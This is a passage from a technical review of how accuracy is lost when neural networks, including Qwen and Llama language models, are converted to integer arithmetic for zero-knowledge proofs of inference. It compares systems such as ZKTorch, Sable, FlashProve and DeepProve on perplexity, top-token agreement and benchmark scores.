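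The researchers also proved five other networks without reporting accuracy, on the grounds that these had no classification benchmark. That holds for the language model, the image generator and the two recommendation models, but MobileNet v2 sorts ImageNet photographs into 1,000 categories and would have been the most demanding test of the four classifiers.

### ZKTorch and the MLPerf baselines

*ZKTorch* (Chen, Tang and Kang, 2025) went beyond ten-class image classification and proved every network in the edge category of MLPerf Inference, an industry benchmark suite that fixes a task, dataset and reference score for each network. It also proved the speech recognizer RNN-T, from an earlier edition of the suite, and the language model LLaMA-2-7B. Six of the networks have accuracy scores.

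| Model | Parameters | Task and dataset | Measure | Reference score | Integer score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 25.6 million | Classifying photographs (ImageNet) | Accuracy | 76.456% | 76.038% |
| RetinaNet | 34 million | Locating objects in photographs (OpenImages) | Mean average precision | 0.3757 | 0.3753 |
| 3D-UNet | 19 million | Outlining kidneys and tumours in scans (KiTS19) | Mean overlap with experts' outlines | 86.17% | 86.18% |
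| RNN-T | 120 million | Transcribing speech (LibriSpeech) | Word error rate, lower is better | 7.45% | 7.49% |
| BERT | 110 million | Answering questions about a passage (SQuAD) | F1, word overlap with the right answer | 90.874% | 90.104% |
| GPT-J | 6 billion | Summarizing news (CNN/DailyMail) | ROUGE-1, ROUGE-2 and ROUGE-L, overlap with a human summary | 42.99, 20.12, 29.99 | 43.47, 20.26, 30.01 |

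The two largest losses are 0.77 points for BERT and 0.42 points for ResNet-50. The ResNet-50 loss amounts to 209 of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, which is unlikely to be due to chance. Even if 10,000 predictions had changed between right and wrong, with gains and losses equally likely, the net change would typically be only about 100. Quantization is the obvious possible cause, but the comparison doesn't isolate it, because the reference scores are the suite's standard baselines and Chen and colleagues do not describe running the floating-point networks in their own setup.

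GPT-J's scores all went up. ROUGE compares a generated summary with a human one, so an average over the same articles can change only if some of the generated summaries changed. The gain is therefore evidence that the integer model writes different summaries from the floating-point model. Chen and colleagues present the table as showing that proof-compatible execution does not reduce quality, which can also be true, because summaries can change without getting worse.

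The 3D-UNet score hardly moved, partly because it measures the overlap between predicted and correct regions. The network labels every point of a scan, and even the one block in ZKTorch's proof has about 2.1 million points. Changing the labels of a few thousand points along the edge of a kidney would barely affect the score.

The table leaves out two of the larger models, LLaMA-2-7B and the image generator Stable Diffusion XL (3.5 billion parameters). The researchers proved both but gave no quality score for either. GPT-J is therefore the only network above 120 million parameters with a measured result.

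Chen and colleagues set the scale using what they call 10 bits of quantization for every network except GPT-J, which got 12. If this means 10 and 12 fractional bits, neighbouring values are about 0.001 and 0.00024 apart. They say they followed scaling techniques similar to those in *ZKML*, but they do not explain GPT-J's two extra bits or report scores at other widths, so it is unclear whether 10 bits is well above the width at which these networks' accuracy collapses or close to it.

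### The bit budget of a large field

ZKTorch and several other systems for classifiers work in a field with a 254-bit prime.

*Bionetta* uses the power-of-two scaling described in the first section, with ρ for the number of fractional bits. For the product of two encoded numbers x and y, the technical report proves that the error is at most

2^−ρ · β + 2^−2ρ, where β = 2 · max(|x|, |y|).

In the first section's example, 0.2 × −0.3 with ρ = 5, the error bound is about 0.020 and the actual error is about 0.0014. Each extra bit roughly halves the bound, as long as the results still fit in the field.

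Suppose a layer adds up N products of inputs smaller than 2^a and weights smaller than 2^w, all with f fractional bits. The sum then needs at most

a + w + log₂N + 2f

bits. The widest sums in ResNet-50 have 4,608 terms (a window of 3 × 3 pixels across 512 channels), which adds 13 bits. Allowing generously for inputs up to 1,024 and weights up to 8 adds another 10 and 3. With 10 fractional bits, the total is 26 + 20 = 46 bits. The 254-bit field can hold positive and negative integers up to about 2^252, so more than 200 bits are left over, and f could rise to 113 before a sum overflowed.

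In a field with a prime just under 2^31, such as Sable's, the same sum has only 30 bits, which would leave 2 fractional bits under a single fixed scale. Near-zero accuracy losses in a large field are therefore weak evidence that systems using small fields for speed would lose as little.

The calculation covers one layer at a time, so it assumes that the system rescales between layers. Without rescaling, values soon outgrow even a 254-bit field. *Bionetta* cites a maximum scale for keras2circom of 10^(76/ℓ) for a network with ℓ layers, which is about 50 fractional bits for 5 layers, 25 for 10 and 5 for 50. A network as deep as ResNet-50 would have to represent numbers in steps of about 0.03.

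Bionetta's form of rescaling, which its developers call a precision cut, drops the lowest bits of an intermediate result. Their example computes x⁵ with ρ = 80. Without any cuts, the result would have 400 fractional bits, far more than the field can hold. The circuit instead computes x³, which has 240 fractional bits, and drops 160 of them. It then multiplies by x², which brings the number back to 240 fractional bits, and drops 160 again to leave 80. No intermediate value has more than 240. In a neural network, the cut adds no work at a ReLU, because the proof already contains every bit of the number to check its sign.

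The developers ran five image networks on 100,000 random inputs, in TensorFlow, a standard machine-learning library, and through the circuit. The largest relative error in the output scores was 0.52% with 15 fractional bits, 0.0037% with 30, 0.0002% with 45 and 0.00009% with 60. If rounding in the integer model were the only cause, every 15 extra bits would cut the error by a factor of about 33,000, but going from 45 to 60 bits only halved it. The error levels off near one part in a million. FP32 rounding could add up to roughly that much over many layers, so most of the remaining difference at 60 bits may come from TensorFlow.

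ZKTorch's 10 bits are far below the 113 that the field would allow, probably because of the lookup tables. In *ZKML*, a table can have no more entries than the circuit has rows. Covering inputs from −32 to 32 with f fractional bits takes 64 × 2^f entries, so a circuit with 2^20 rows allows at most 14 fractional bits, regardless of the field. *TeleSparse* alters the network itself, partly by narrowing the range of its activations so that smaller tables suffice. The method reduces the prover's memory use by 67% and its running time by 46%, but lowers accuracy by about 1% on vision transformers, ResNets and MobileNets. That loss includes the effect of altering the network, so it does not measure the effect of quantization alone.

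A large field doesn't guarantee a small loss either. *Bionetta* reports a significant error in the outputs of deep-prove, a competing system, but gives no figure.

### Why small errors rarely change a class

Rounding changes a classifier's answer only if it closes the gap between the two highest scores. Suppose a ten-class network produces scores whose vector has length 20 on some image, and take Bionetta's worst error at 15 bits, 0.52%. The error vector then has length 0.104, and it can change the gap between two scores by at most √2 × 0.104, or about 0.15. An image is safe if its top score leads by more than that. With a lead of 0.15, softmax makes the top class only 1.16 times as probable as the runner-up, and such close calls should be rare for a network that gets 99% of digits right. (Bionetta's developers measured the error on random noise, so it may be different for real images.)

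ImageNet has 1,000 categories, many of them similar breeds of dog, so a network has more chances of a near-tie. ResNet-50's loss of 0.42 points fits that explanation, since the ten-class networks in *ZKML* lost at most 0.01. But the two results come from different compilers, and Chen and colleagues do not list the scales behind their accuracy scores, so the number of classes may not explain the difference.

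### Scores computed without a proof

Almost none of these accuracy figures can have come from complete proofs, because proving is too slow. One ZKTorch proof for ResNet-50 takes 6,270 seconds, so proving all 50,000 ImageNet images one after another would take nearly ten years on the same server. A single 3D-UNet proof takes six and a half days. Chen and colleagues proved BERT on an input of one token and GPT-J on an input of two. Those inputs are too short for answering questions about a passage or summarizing a news article. They do not say how they computed the scores, but they must have run the integer arithmetic without proving it.

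The case is less clear for the smaller networks in *ZKML*. Its MNIST network takes 2.45 seconds per proof, so proving 10,000 images would take about seven hours. VGG-16 takes 637 seconds per proof, so the same number would take about 74 days.

Measuring accuracy without the cryptography is reasonable, since a prover has to compute all the integers before it can prove anything about them. The measured accuracy carries over if the program that computed the scores and the circuit agree on every rounding rule, table entry and range limit. If the program rounds to the nearest integer and the circuit rounds down, the published accuracy is for a different model from the one being proved. Chen and colleagues call the equivalence of circuit and original computation a major concern for all systems of this kind, and they leave a formal proof of it outside the scope of their work. An easy partial check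 is to run the prover on a handful of test images and compare the circuit's output scores with the program's, integer by integer. Comparing only the predicted classes would miss most rounding mismatches, because rounding rarely changes a classifier's answer.

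## Measured loss in language models

Rounding changes a language model's top answer much more often than a classifier's. The Qwen models discussed below choose among about 152,000 tokens at every position, often with several nearly tied, while an image classifier chooses once per image among ten or a thousand classes. In the fullest published test of a provable language model, the integer version's top token differed from the original's at about one position in seven, but its scores on a knowledge test and a mathematics test fell by less than two points.

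### Qwen2.5-32B against two 8-bit formats

Solberg compared Sable's integer version of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct with the BF16 original and with two 8-bit versions of the kind that providers already serve. One uses FP8, an 8-bit floating-point format. The other uses SmoothQuant, which scales down unusually large activations, scales up the matching weights to compensate, and rounds both to 8-bit integers (INT8). Solberg simulated these two by rounding values to 8 bits and doing the arithmetic in BF16, so results on real 8-bit hardware could differ slightly. Solberg ran the integer model on a fast engine without proving the results, but checked that the engine gave the same scores and top tokens as the program that supplies the prover's integers.

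Solberg measured perplexity and agreement on the test portion of WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles, cut into 145 windows of 2,048 tokens, which gives 296,815 predictions. The MMLU test gave each version five worked examples before each of 14,042 multiple-choice questions, and the version's answer was the letter with the highest score. The GSM8K test, a set of 1,319 grade-school mathematics problems, gave each version eight worked examples. Each version then generated a solution of up to 256 tokens, always choosing the most likely token, and the solution counted as correct if its final number was right.

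| Version of Qwen2.5-32B | Perplexity | Change from BF16 | Next token correct | Agreement with BF16 | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 5.151 | | 62.0% | | 83.2% | 88.6% |
| FP8 | 5.186 | +0.7% | 61.9% | 95.5% | 83.0% | 88.4% |
| SmoothQuant INT8 | 5.231 | +1.6% | 61.7% | 93.9% | 83.2% | 88.2% |
| Sable's integer model | 5.580 | +8.3% | 60.4% | 86.3% | 81.8% | 88.0% |

Each perplexity is uncertain by about 0.33, nearly ten times the gap between FP8 and BF16, mostly because some windows are harder to predict than others. But all four versions were evaluated on the same windows, so most of this uncertainty cancels when Solberg compares two versions window by window. These comparisons give 95% intervals of 0.6% to 0.8% for the FP8 loss and 7.3% to 9.5% for the integer model's loss.

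An 8.3% rise in perplexity means that the geometric mean probability of the actual next token falls from 19.4% to 17.9%. Both comparison formats also have 8-bit weights and activations, so 8-bit matrix products don't have to lose this much accuracy. Solberg traces about a third of the loss to the queries and keys in the attention layers, which Sable also rounds to 8 bits. SmoothQuant had the advantage of calibration on WikiText-2's training portion, while Sable used technical text. This difference doesn't explain the loss, because the integer model's perplexity was still 8.3% above BF16's after Solberg recalibrated it on WikiText-2.

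The top token changed at about 40,700 positions, but the number of correct predictions fell by about 4,700. Most changes therefore either replaced one wrong token with another or were gains and losses of correct tokens that offset each other. Solberg's comparison does not include a second BF16 run, so it is unclear how much of the disagreement would appear without quantization. For comparison, moving from BF16 to FP8 changes about one top token in 22, and moving to Sable's integer model changes about one in seven.

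At that rate, few long replies would stay the same word for word. If solutions to mathematics problems diverged as often as Wikipedia text, and independently at each position, about one 100-token solution in 2.5 million would be unchanged. Both assumptions are doubtful, but the GSM8K score can't show how many solutions changed because it depends only on the final number. The integer model lost only 0.6 points, or about 8 problems, but it could have worded nearly every solution differently. On MMLU it lost 1.4 points, or about 200 questions. Based on the two MMLU scores alone, anywhere from 1.4% to 35% of the answers could have changed.

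### Two Qwen3 models

Solberg repeated the test on two newer models. Qwen3-32B has the same depth and width as Qwen2.5-32B. Qwen3-30B-A3B is a mixture-of-experts model. Each of its layers has 128 blocks of weights, called experts, and uses only 8 of them for each token.

| Model and version | Perplexity change from BF16 | Agreement with BF16 | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, BF16 | | | 81.8% | 93.9% |
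| Qwen3-32B, FP8 | +0.5% | 94.8% | 81.9% | 94.3% |
| Qwen3-32B, SmoothQuant INT8 | +1.7% | 92.4% | 81.8% | 94.2% |
| Qwen3-32B, Sable's integer model | +6.6% | 82.4% | 80.4% | 92.2% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, BF16 | | | 79.6% | 92.7% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, FP8 | +0.3% | 95.9% | 79.3% | 92.2% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, SmoothQuant INT8 | −0.4% | 95.5% | 79.5% | 92.1% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, Sable's integer model | +1.9% | 88.7% | 78.0% | 91.4% |

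The three integer models rank differently on each measure. Qwen3-32B's perplexity rose less than Qwen2.5-32B's, but it agreed with its original less often. The perplexity of Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture of experts, rose less than a quarter as much as Qwen2.5-32B's, yet it lost slightly more on MMLU (1.6 points against 1.4), where someone who knew only the perplexities would have expected almost no loss.

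The GSM8K losses on the Qwen3 models are probably real. The BF16 version of Qwen3-32B solved 54 problems that the integer model missed, and the integer model solved 31 that BF16 missed. The difference is 23 problems, while chance alone would typically produce a difference of about 9 among these 85. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, the counts are 50 and 32. The difference of 18 is weaker evidence of a real loss because it is closer to the 9 or so that chance would typically produce. If a similar number of problems changed on Qwen2.5-32B, its loss of about 8 problems could easily be due to chance.

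GSM8K has too few problems to confirm that two versions of a model are within 1 point of each other. On Qwen3-32B, about 6.4% of problems changed between right and wrong. At that rate, Singh's formula gives a required sample of about 1,000 problems for a 2-point margin and about 4,000 for a 1-point margin.

These losses also depend heavily on calibration. An earlier version of Solberg divided the available precision differently between the queries and the keys, and its integer models scored about 4.0 points below BF16 on MMLU for Qwen3-32B and 4.6 points below for Qwen3-30B-A3B. The newer division raised those scores by 2.6 and 3.0 points without adding any work to the proof. Two integer versions of the same checkpoint can therefore differ more from each other on a benchmark than the better one differs from the original.

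### Smaller answer margins

Solberg found one reason why errors of similar size did more damage to the Qwen3 models in their margins on MMLU. The margin is the gap between the scores of the best and second-best answer letters. It equals the natural logarithm of the ratio of the two letters' probabilities, so it is measured in nats. On every seventh question, about 2,000 in all, the three models compared as follows.

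| Model | Median margin in BF16 | Best letter's probability, relative to the second |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 8.3 nats | about 4,000 times |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 5.8 nats | about 330 times |
| Qwen3-32B | 5.6 nats | about 270 times |

The three integer models had errors of 1.8 to 2.3 nats on the margin. An error of 2 nats would not change the answer to a question with the median margin, which is at least 5.6 nats for every model. The answers that change are mostly those with margins of 2 nats or less, and a model with a smaller median margin usually has more of them. If margins followed an exponential distribution, for example, 22% of questions would have a margin below 2 nats when the median is 5.6, and 15% when it is 8.3. The share of changed answers would be smaller in both cases, because only errors that favor the second-best letter can change the answer.

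To test the explanation, Solberg calculated how often the Qwen3 answers flipped at each margin size and applied those rates to Qwen2.5's margins. This gave an estimate of how often the Qwen3 answers would have flipped if the models had been as confident as Qwen2.5. The difference in margins accounted for about 85% of the excess flips on Qwen3-30B-A3B and about 60% on Qwen3-32B, so the rest must have another cause.

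Solberg took these measurements on the Qwen3 models with the earlier calibration, when their MMLU losses were much larger than Qwen2.5's. With the newer calibration, Qwen3-32B loses 1.4 points, the same as Qwen2.5-32B, and Qwen3-30B-A3B loses 1.6. The Qwen3 models still have smaller margins, because the margins are a property of the BF16 models, but this no longer makes much difference to the net loss. The newer calibration may have reduced the errors on the Qwen3 models, or more of the flips may now cancel out. Repeating the margin measurement would distinguish these two explanations.

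A model's margins can also differ between kinds of text. To predict how often a proved model's answers will differ from the floating-point model's on medical questions, for example, a tester would need the floating-point model's margins on those questions. The tester can measure them without an integer model.

### A change of answer style

The loss on GSM8K has a different explanation. Both Qwen3 models can either answer directly or reason at length first. Solberg prompted them without a chat template, the fixed text that normally marks the user's and the model's turns. In this setting, Qwen3-32B sometimes began its answer with a phrase such as "Okay, let's see..." and worked through the problem in a long, informal style. The integer version did this much more often than the BF16 version.

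| Version of Qwen3-32B | Answers in the step-by-step style | Share of all answers | GSM8K score |
|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 92 | 7.0% | 93.9% |
| FP8 | 43 | 3.3% | 94.3% |
| SmoothQuant INT8 | 324 | 24.6% | 94.2% |
| Sable's integer model | 527 | 40.0% | 92.2% |

Step-by-step answers often ran past 256 tokens, the limit used for Qwen2.5, before reaching a final number. Under that limit, the score would mostly have reflected how often each version switched style, so Solberg raised the limit to 1,024 tokens for the Qwen3 models. Step-by-step answers were still right less often than direct ones. The integer model got 89.2% of its step-by-step answers and 94.2% of its direct answers right, compared with 84.8% and 94.6% for BF16.

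The two versions are almost equally accurate when they answer directly, and the integer model is more accurate when it answers step by step. It scores lower overall because it answers step by step much more often, and those answers are less accurate than direct ones. If it answered step by step on only 7.0% of problems, as BF16 does, and kept its own accuracy in each style, it would score 93.9%, the same as BF16. Solberg therefore describes the loss as mostly a change of style.

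That calculation assumes that the style itself lowers accuracy. The model may instead switch styles on harder problems, which it would be more likely to get wrong anyway. The SmoothQuant version gives some reason to doubt the assumption. It used the step-by-step style on 232 more problems than BF16 did. If the style lowered accuracy by 5 points on those problems, the overall score should have fallen by about 0.9 points, but it was 0.3 points higher. Comparing the two styles on the same problems would separate the effect of style from that of difficulty. Qwen3-30B-A3B never switched styles and still lost 1.4 points, so a change of style cannot explain its loss.

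Small numerical errors can evidently move a model from one way of answering to another when the choice depends on the first few tokens. Two fifths of the answers have a different form, which a reader would notice at once, but the benchmark score falls by only 1.7 points. The effect may also depend on the prompt. A chat template might fix the style from the start and remove most of the difference, or it might reveal another difference that the plain prompt hides.

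### Loss from 4-bit weights and loss from integer arithmetic

FlashProve, which Anthropic released in November 2026, proves a much larger model, Llama 4 Maverick. This model is a mixture of experts with about 400 billion parameters, and it uses about 16 billion of them for each token. FlashProve starts from a third party's 4-bit release of the weights and replaces the network with an integer function that uses lookup tables. Getting from the original 16-bit model to the proved one therefore takes two steps, rounding the weights to 4 bits and converting the arithmetic to integers.

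According to Solberg, FlashProve's top token differs from the 16-bit model's at 6.8% of positions on one set of text from WikiText-2 and at 9.4% on another, and its developers ran no task benchmark. Solberg's summary does not separate the loss due to the 4-bit weights from the loss due to the integer arithmetic. It also does not specify whether "the 16-bit model" is the original Maverick or the 4-bit release computed in 16-bit arithmetic. If it is the 4-bit release, the figures measure only the effect of the integer arithmetic, and any loss from the 4-bit weights would be additional.

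Suppose the reference is the original model. Let a be the disagreement between the original and the 4-bit release in floating point, b the disagreement between that release and the integer model, and t the total. The same reasoning that bounded run-to-run variation earlier gives

|t − a| ≤ b ≤ t + a.

If a were 4%, a total of 6.8% would put b between 2.8% and 10.8%. The total alone barely constrains b, since either step could account for all of it. Running the 4-bit release in 16-bit arithmetic on the same text would give both a and b directly. Some of the loss very likely comes from the weights, because the 4-bit versions of Cloudflare's decision models that Blagojevich and Sunderland tested changed 3% to 5% of answers without any conversion to a provable form.

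Separating the two sources of disagreement shows which one to fix. If the 4-bit release causes most of the disagreement, a prover that starts from 8-bit weights would agree with the original model more often, and the integer arithmetic could stay as it is. If the integer arithmetic causes most of it, better weights would not help much. A customer whose provider already serves the 4-bit release only needs to know b, because that customer never receives the original model's answers.

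FlashProve's disagreement is lower than Sable's 11.3% to 17.6%, even though FlashProve's weights have half as many bits. One plausible reason is that FlashProve's field uses a prime of about 64 bits, which leaves more room for precise intermediate values than Sable's 31-bit prime. But the two systems prove different models, and nobody has run both conversions on the same checkpoint.

*Anthropic Releases FlashProve* (Razzaq, 2026) describes a speed comparison in which the prover used Maverick's public 4-bit weights and the ordinary server ran the model in FP8. The fidelity figures compare the proved model with a 16-bit version instead. Neither comparison measures how often the proved model agrees with the FP8 model, which a customer of an FP8 service would need to know.

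### Claims of little or no loss

There is much less evidence about the fidelity of most other systems for language models. Some of the earlier work focused on whether a proof was feasible at all. zkLLM, from 2024, was one of the first systems designed specifically for language models and proved models with up to 13 billion parameters. Its method for attention balances accuracy against running time and memory. Solberg notes that zkLLM and zkGPT both approximate the nonlinear functions without fixing exactly which integer function the provider serves. An accuracy figure for either system would therefore apply only to a single implementation.

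The abstract of *zkGPT* (Qu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) reports a proof of GPT-2 inference in under 25 seconds, 185 times faster than *ZKML*, but does not mention accuracy. The proved version of GPT-2 has only 124 million parameters, less than a two-hundredth of the size of Sable's models.

*DeepProve* (Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues, 2026) proves whole replies from GPT-2 and Gemma 3, an open model from Google, "without any significant loss in accuracy". The abstract doesn't name the measure or dataset behind this statement. The software's README gives a cosine similarity of at least 99.6% between the 12-bit quantized GPT-2 and the floating-point model, but no corresponding figure for Gemma 3.

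Cosine similarity measures whether two vectors point in the same direction. For score vectors z and z′ it is

cos = Σ zᵢz′ᵢ / (‖z‖ · ‖z′‖),

which is 1 when one vector is a positive multiple of the other. A value of 99.6% sounds close to perfect, but it corresponds to a relative error of at least √(1 − 0.996²), or about 8.9%. The worst error that Bionetta's developers found in their image networks with 15 fractional bits was 0.52%.

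Two models' output scores can have high cosine similarity even when their top tokens differ. For example, if two tokens score −100 and −101 in the floating-point model and the integer model swaps those scores, the top token changes but the cosine similarity is 20,200/20,201, or 99.995%. Adding a constant to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged, but a large enough constant brings the cosine similarity as close to 1 as desired. If the README's figure refers to output scores, it is weak evidence of how many of GPT-2's answers changed.

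The abstract of *NanoZK* makes the strongest claim, that its lookup tables "preserve model perplexity exactly". The claim is about models roughly the size of GPT-2, and the abstract does not identify the text used to measure perplexity. The claim covers only the tables for softmax, normalization and GELU (a smooth function similar to ReLU), not any loss from rounding the weights and activations. An agreement rate on the same text would show whether individual predictions changed even though the perplexity did not.

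*OpenLLM* (Yang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) reports "improved numerical fidelity" after accuracy tests of its approximations, but the abstract gives no figures and no baseline. The system builds a model out of reusable proofs for single operations, such as one nonlinear function. Accuracy on single operations would not be enough to establish the accuracy of the whole model, because errors pass through dozens of layers before they reach the output.

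These claims may all be true. GPT-2 may well be easy to quantize with 12 or more bits, and a system that works in a large field can use more precision than Sable. But a result on GPT-2 is weak evidence about a model with 30 billion parameters, because one conversion program produced perplexity losses from 1.9% to 8.3% on three models of roughly that size. Solberg's figures look worse than the other systems' partly because they come from more measurements and harder tests.

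The table collects the end-to-end figures. A dash marks a figure missing from the abstracts and descriptions cited above, not a loss of zero. Task changes are in percentage points.

| System | Model | Reference format | Perplexity change | Top-token agreement | Task change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | BF16 | +8.3% | 86.3% | MMLU −1.4, GSM8K −0.6 |
| Sable | Qwen3-32B | BF16 | +6.6% | 82.4% | MMLU −1.4, GSM8K −1.7 |
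| Sable | Qwen3-30B-A3B | BF16 | +1.9% | 88.7% | MMLU −1.6, GSM8K −1.4 |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 4-bit release | 16-bit | — | 93.2% and 90.6% on two sets of text | No task benchmark run |
| DeepProve | GPT-2, 12-bit | Floating point | — | — (cosine similarity at least 99.6%) | — |
| DeepProve | Gemma 3 | — | — | — | — ("without any significant loss") |
| NanoZK | GPT-2 scale | — | None from lookup tables | — | — |
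| OpenLLM | — | — | — | — | — |
| zkGPT | GPT-2 | — | — | — | — |
| zkLLM | Up to 13 billion parameters | — | — | — | — |

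## Which steps lose accuracy and what precision costs to prove

Sable's integer version of Qwen2.5-32B multiplies 8-bit numbers, as the FP8 and SmoothQuant versions do, but its perplexity rises far more. The difference must therefore come from the choice of scales and from the steps between the matrix products, which conventional quantization leaves in floating point.

### Quantizing for proofs and for speed

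Engineers who quantize a network for speed want smaller weights and faster matrix products. They can leave softmax, normalization and rescaling in floating point because these steps take little of the running time. They can also compute a new scale from each token's largest activation in almost no extra time. In a proof, softmax, normalization and rescaling also need integer arithmetic or fixed tables, and a scale that depends on the input adds to what the prover has to show.

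Yoon and colleagues therefore require a scheme to be "statically compilable", meaning its operations, public constants and tables are the same for every input. Their main experiments use one calibrated scale per activation tensor, which the prover can treat as a known constant. But one unusually large value makes the scale coarse for every token. If the calibrated maximum is 100, the step between neighbouring 8-bit values is 100/127, or about 0.79, and a token whose activations are all below 0.39 in magnitude becomes a row of zeros. A scale for that token alone would have a step of about 0.003.

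Sable's row-by-row scales avoid this. For the row 1,000, −300, 45, the smallest power of two that brings every entry between −127 and 127 is 8, and dividing by it gives 125, −37 and 6 after rounding. The prover supplies the exponent 3 and the three rounded integers. Two table lookups per entry establish that the rounding is correct and the result is in range. The prover must also show that a smaller exponent would not have worked, since otherwise it could pick a coarser scale and change the output. It points to the entry 1,000, which gives 250 when divided by 4, above the limit of 127.

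This requires one committed value (a number the prover fixes before the checks begin) and two lookups per entry, plus a few values per row. For queries, keys and values, Solberg uses static scales, which require three committed values and two lookups per entry because the proof has to cover clipped values. Choosing scales at run time therefore doesn't always take more work to prove. It also arguably satisfies the definition of static compilability, since the exponent is another intermediate value and the equations are the same for every prompt.

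Yoon and colleagues tested how per-token scales affect accuracy, but did not measure their proving overhead. With 12-bit weights and activations and exact nonlinear functions, per-token scales lowered perplexity in 17 of 18 combinations of model and text. On web text, Llama-3.1-8B's perplexity fell from 17.30 to 9.13, compared with 9.12 for the original model. With 16 bits, every method of choosing scales kept perplexity within about 1.2% of the original, so static scales are good enough if the proof system can accommodate 16 bits.

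### Weights and activations in nine models

The same study covers nine language models: GPT-2 Small, Medium and XL, TinyLlama-1.1B, Llama-3.1-8B, three Qwen2.5 models (3B, 7B and 14B) and the mixture-of-experts model Qwen3-30B-A3B. Yoon and colleagues varied the precision of weights and activations from 8 to 16 bits in steps of 2, and tried lookup tables with 2^n entries, here called n-bit tables, for n = 8, 12, 16 and 24. They kept embeddings and the residual stream (the running sum passed from layer to layer) at 24 bits throughout.

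The integer models were simulated in PyTorch because writing an integer program for each combination would have taken too long. The simulator rounds each tensor to the integers it would have in the proof, multiplies them by their scale, and continues in floating point. On nine matrix products from GPT-2 Small, the simulator's BF16 results differed from true integer arithmetic by about 0.2%, more than twice the error of 16-bit quantization. Small differences between two 16-bit versions may therefore come from the simulator.

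The simulator also leaves several operations in floating point:

- the attention scores (products of queries and keys) and the weighted sums of values
- rotary position embedding, which encodes word order by rotating queries and keys
- masking and sums, including the mean square inside a normalization layer
- the selection of experts in a mixture of experts

A complete integer model has to round in these places too, so its loss would probably be larger.

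Activations needed more bits than weights. Lowering the weights to 8 bits while keeping 16-bit activations raised perplexity by less than about 20% in every model, but lowering the activations to 8 bits while keeping 16-bit weights multiplied perplexity by more than 10 in most models. Most models needed activations of at least 12 or 14 bits to get close to their original perplexity. Sensitivity did not consistently rise or fall with model size.

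Sable also uses 8-bit activations in its matrix products, but its perplexity rises by only 1.9% to 8.3%, probably because of how it sets the scales. Solberg chooses a scale for every row and also applies a fixed random rotation to the activations, compensating for it in the weights. The rotation would change nothing in exact arithmetic, but it spreads unusually large activations over many entries, so the rest of the row keeps more of its precision. The finding about 8-bit activations is therefore best read as applying to activations with one static scale per tensor.

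The researchers also compared next-token probabilities for five of the models, using the best table sizes they had found. On WikiText-2, the mean KL divergence from the BF16 original was 0.004 to 0.015 nats with 16-bit weights and activations, and 0.04 to 0.55 nats with 12 bits. Llama-3.1-8B diverged most at 12 bits and also gained most from per-token scales.

### Lookup tables that ruin a model

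Yoon and colleagues next replaced the nonlinear functions with tables, keeping weights and activations at 16 bits. Each figure below is the perplexity on WikiText-2 divided by that of the same 16-bit model without tables.

| Model | 8-bit tables | 12-bit tables | 16-bit tables |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 1,866 | 1.011 | 1.000 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 3,214 | 1.002 | 1.001 |
| GPT-2 XL | 704 | 1.002 | 1.000 |
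| TinyLlama-1.1B | over 10,000 | 2,356 | 3.07 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | over 10,000 | 125 | 1.000 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | over 10,000 | 5,255 | 1,497 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | over 10,000 | 1,248 | 1,127 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | over 10,000 | over 10,000 | 32.5 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | over 10,000 | 148 | 131 |

Llama-3.1-8B's perplexity rises by a factor of 1,127, from about 6 to several thousand, which makes the model useless. The three GPT-2 models lose almost no accuracy even with 12-bit tables, so developers who tested only on GPT-2, as those of several systems in the previous section did, would not have noticed the problem.

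To find the cause, the researchers changed one kind of table at a time in the four worst-affected models. In three of them, the table for the inverse square root in RMSNorm caused nearly all of the accuracy loss. RMSNorm, the normalization layer in most recent language models, divides a vector by the square root of its mean square, so the table supplies 1/√x, where x is the mean square.

| Tables in use | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
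|---|---|---|---|---|
| All functions, 16-bit | 1,127 | 1,497 | 32.5 | 131 |
| RMSNorm only, 16-bit | 1,127 | 1,528 | 32.6 | 1.040 |
| All but RMSNorm, 16-bit | 0.999 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.003 |
| RMSNorm 24-bit, others 16-bit | 1.000 | 0.999 | 1.000 | 1.001 |

In Qwen3-30B-A3B, by contrast, the RMSNorm tables do little harm alone, but the model fails when all the tables are in use. Qwen3 models also normalize each query and key, using separate tables, and those tables alone do no harm either (a ratio of 1.001). Computing only the query and key normalization exactly, while keeping every other table, lowered the ratio from 131 to 1.040. The failure therefore seems to require both kinds of normalization table. One possible explanation is that a coarse RMSNorm table gives the vector the wrong overall size. Exact normalization of the queries and keys would cancel that error, but a table can't if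 the error puts its input outside its calibrated range. The study did not test this explanation.

### Why the inverse square root needs more precision

The trouble comes from spacing the table's entries evenly. Suppose a 16-bit table covers inputs from 0 to 64. Neighbouring entries are 64/65,536 apart, so rounding to the nearest entry moves an input by up to h ≈ 0.0005. The derivative of x^(−1/2) is −½x^(−3/2), and dividing by the function itself gives

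relative error ≈ h / (2x).

The same h that hardly matters for a large input can ruin the result for a small one.

| Table size | Largest input error h | Relative error at x = 1 | Relative error at x = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 bits | 0.00049 | 0.02% | 24% |
| 20 bits | 0.000031 | 0.0015% | 1.5% |
| 24 bits | 0.0000019 | 0.0001% | 0.1% |

Inputs below h lose even more accuracy because they round to zero, where 1/√x is infinite. RMSNorm adds a small constant to x to avoid dividing by zero, but the result for all these inputs then depends only on the constant.

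In Qwen2.5-7B, Yoon and colleagues found a normalization layer whose calibrated range ran from 0 to 65,461. Its lookup table had 65,536 entries, so the step was almost exactly 1, and 66% of the inputs rounded to zero. With a typical constant of 10^−6, the table's entry at zero would be 1,000. A mean square of 0.25 would round to zero and produce 1,000 instead of the correct 2, making the layer's output 500 times too large.

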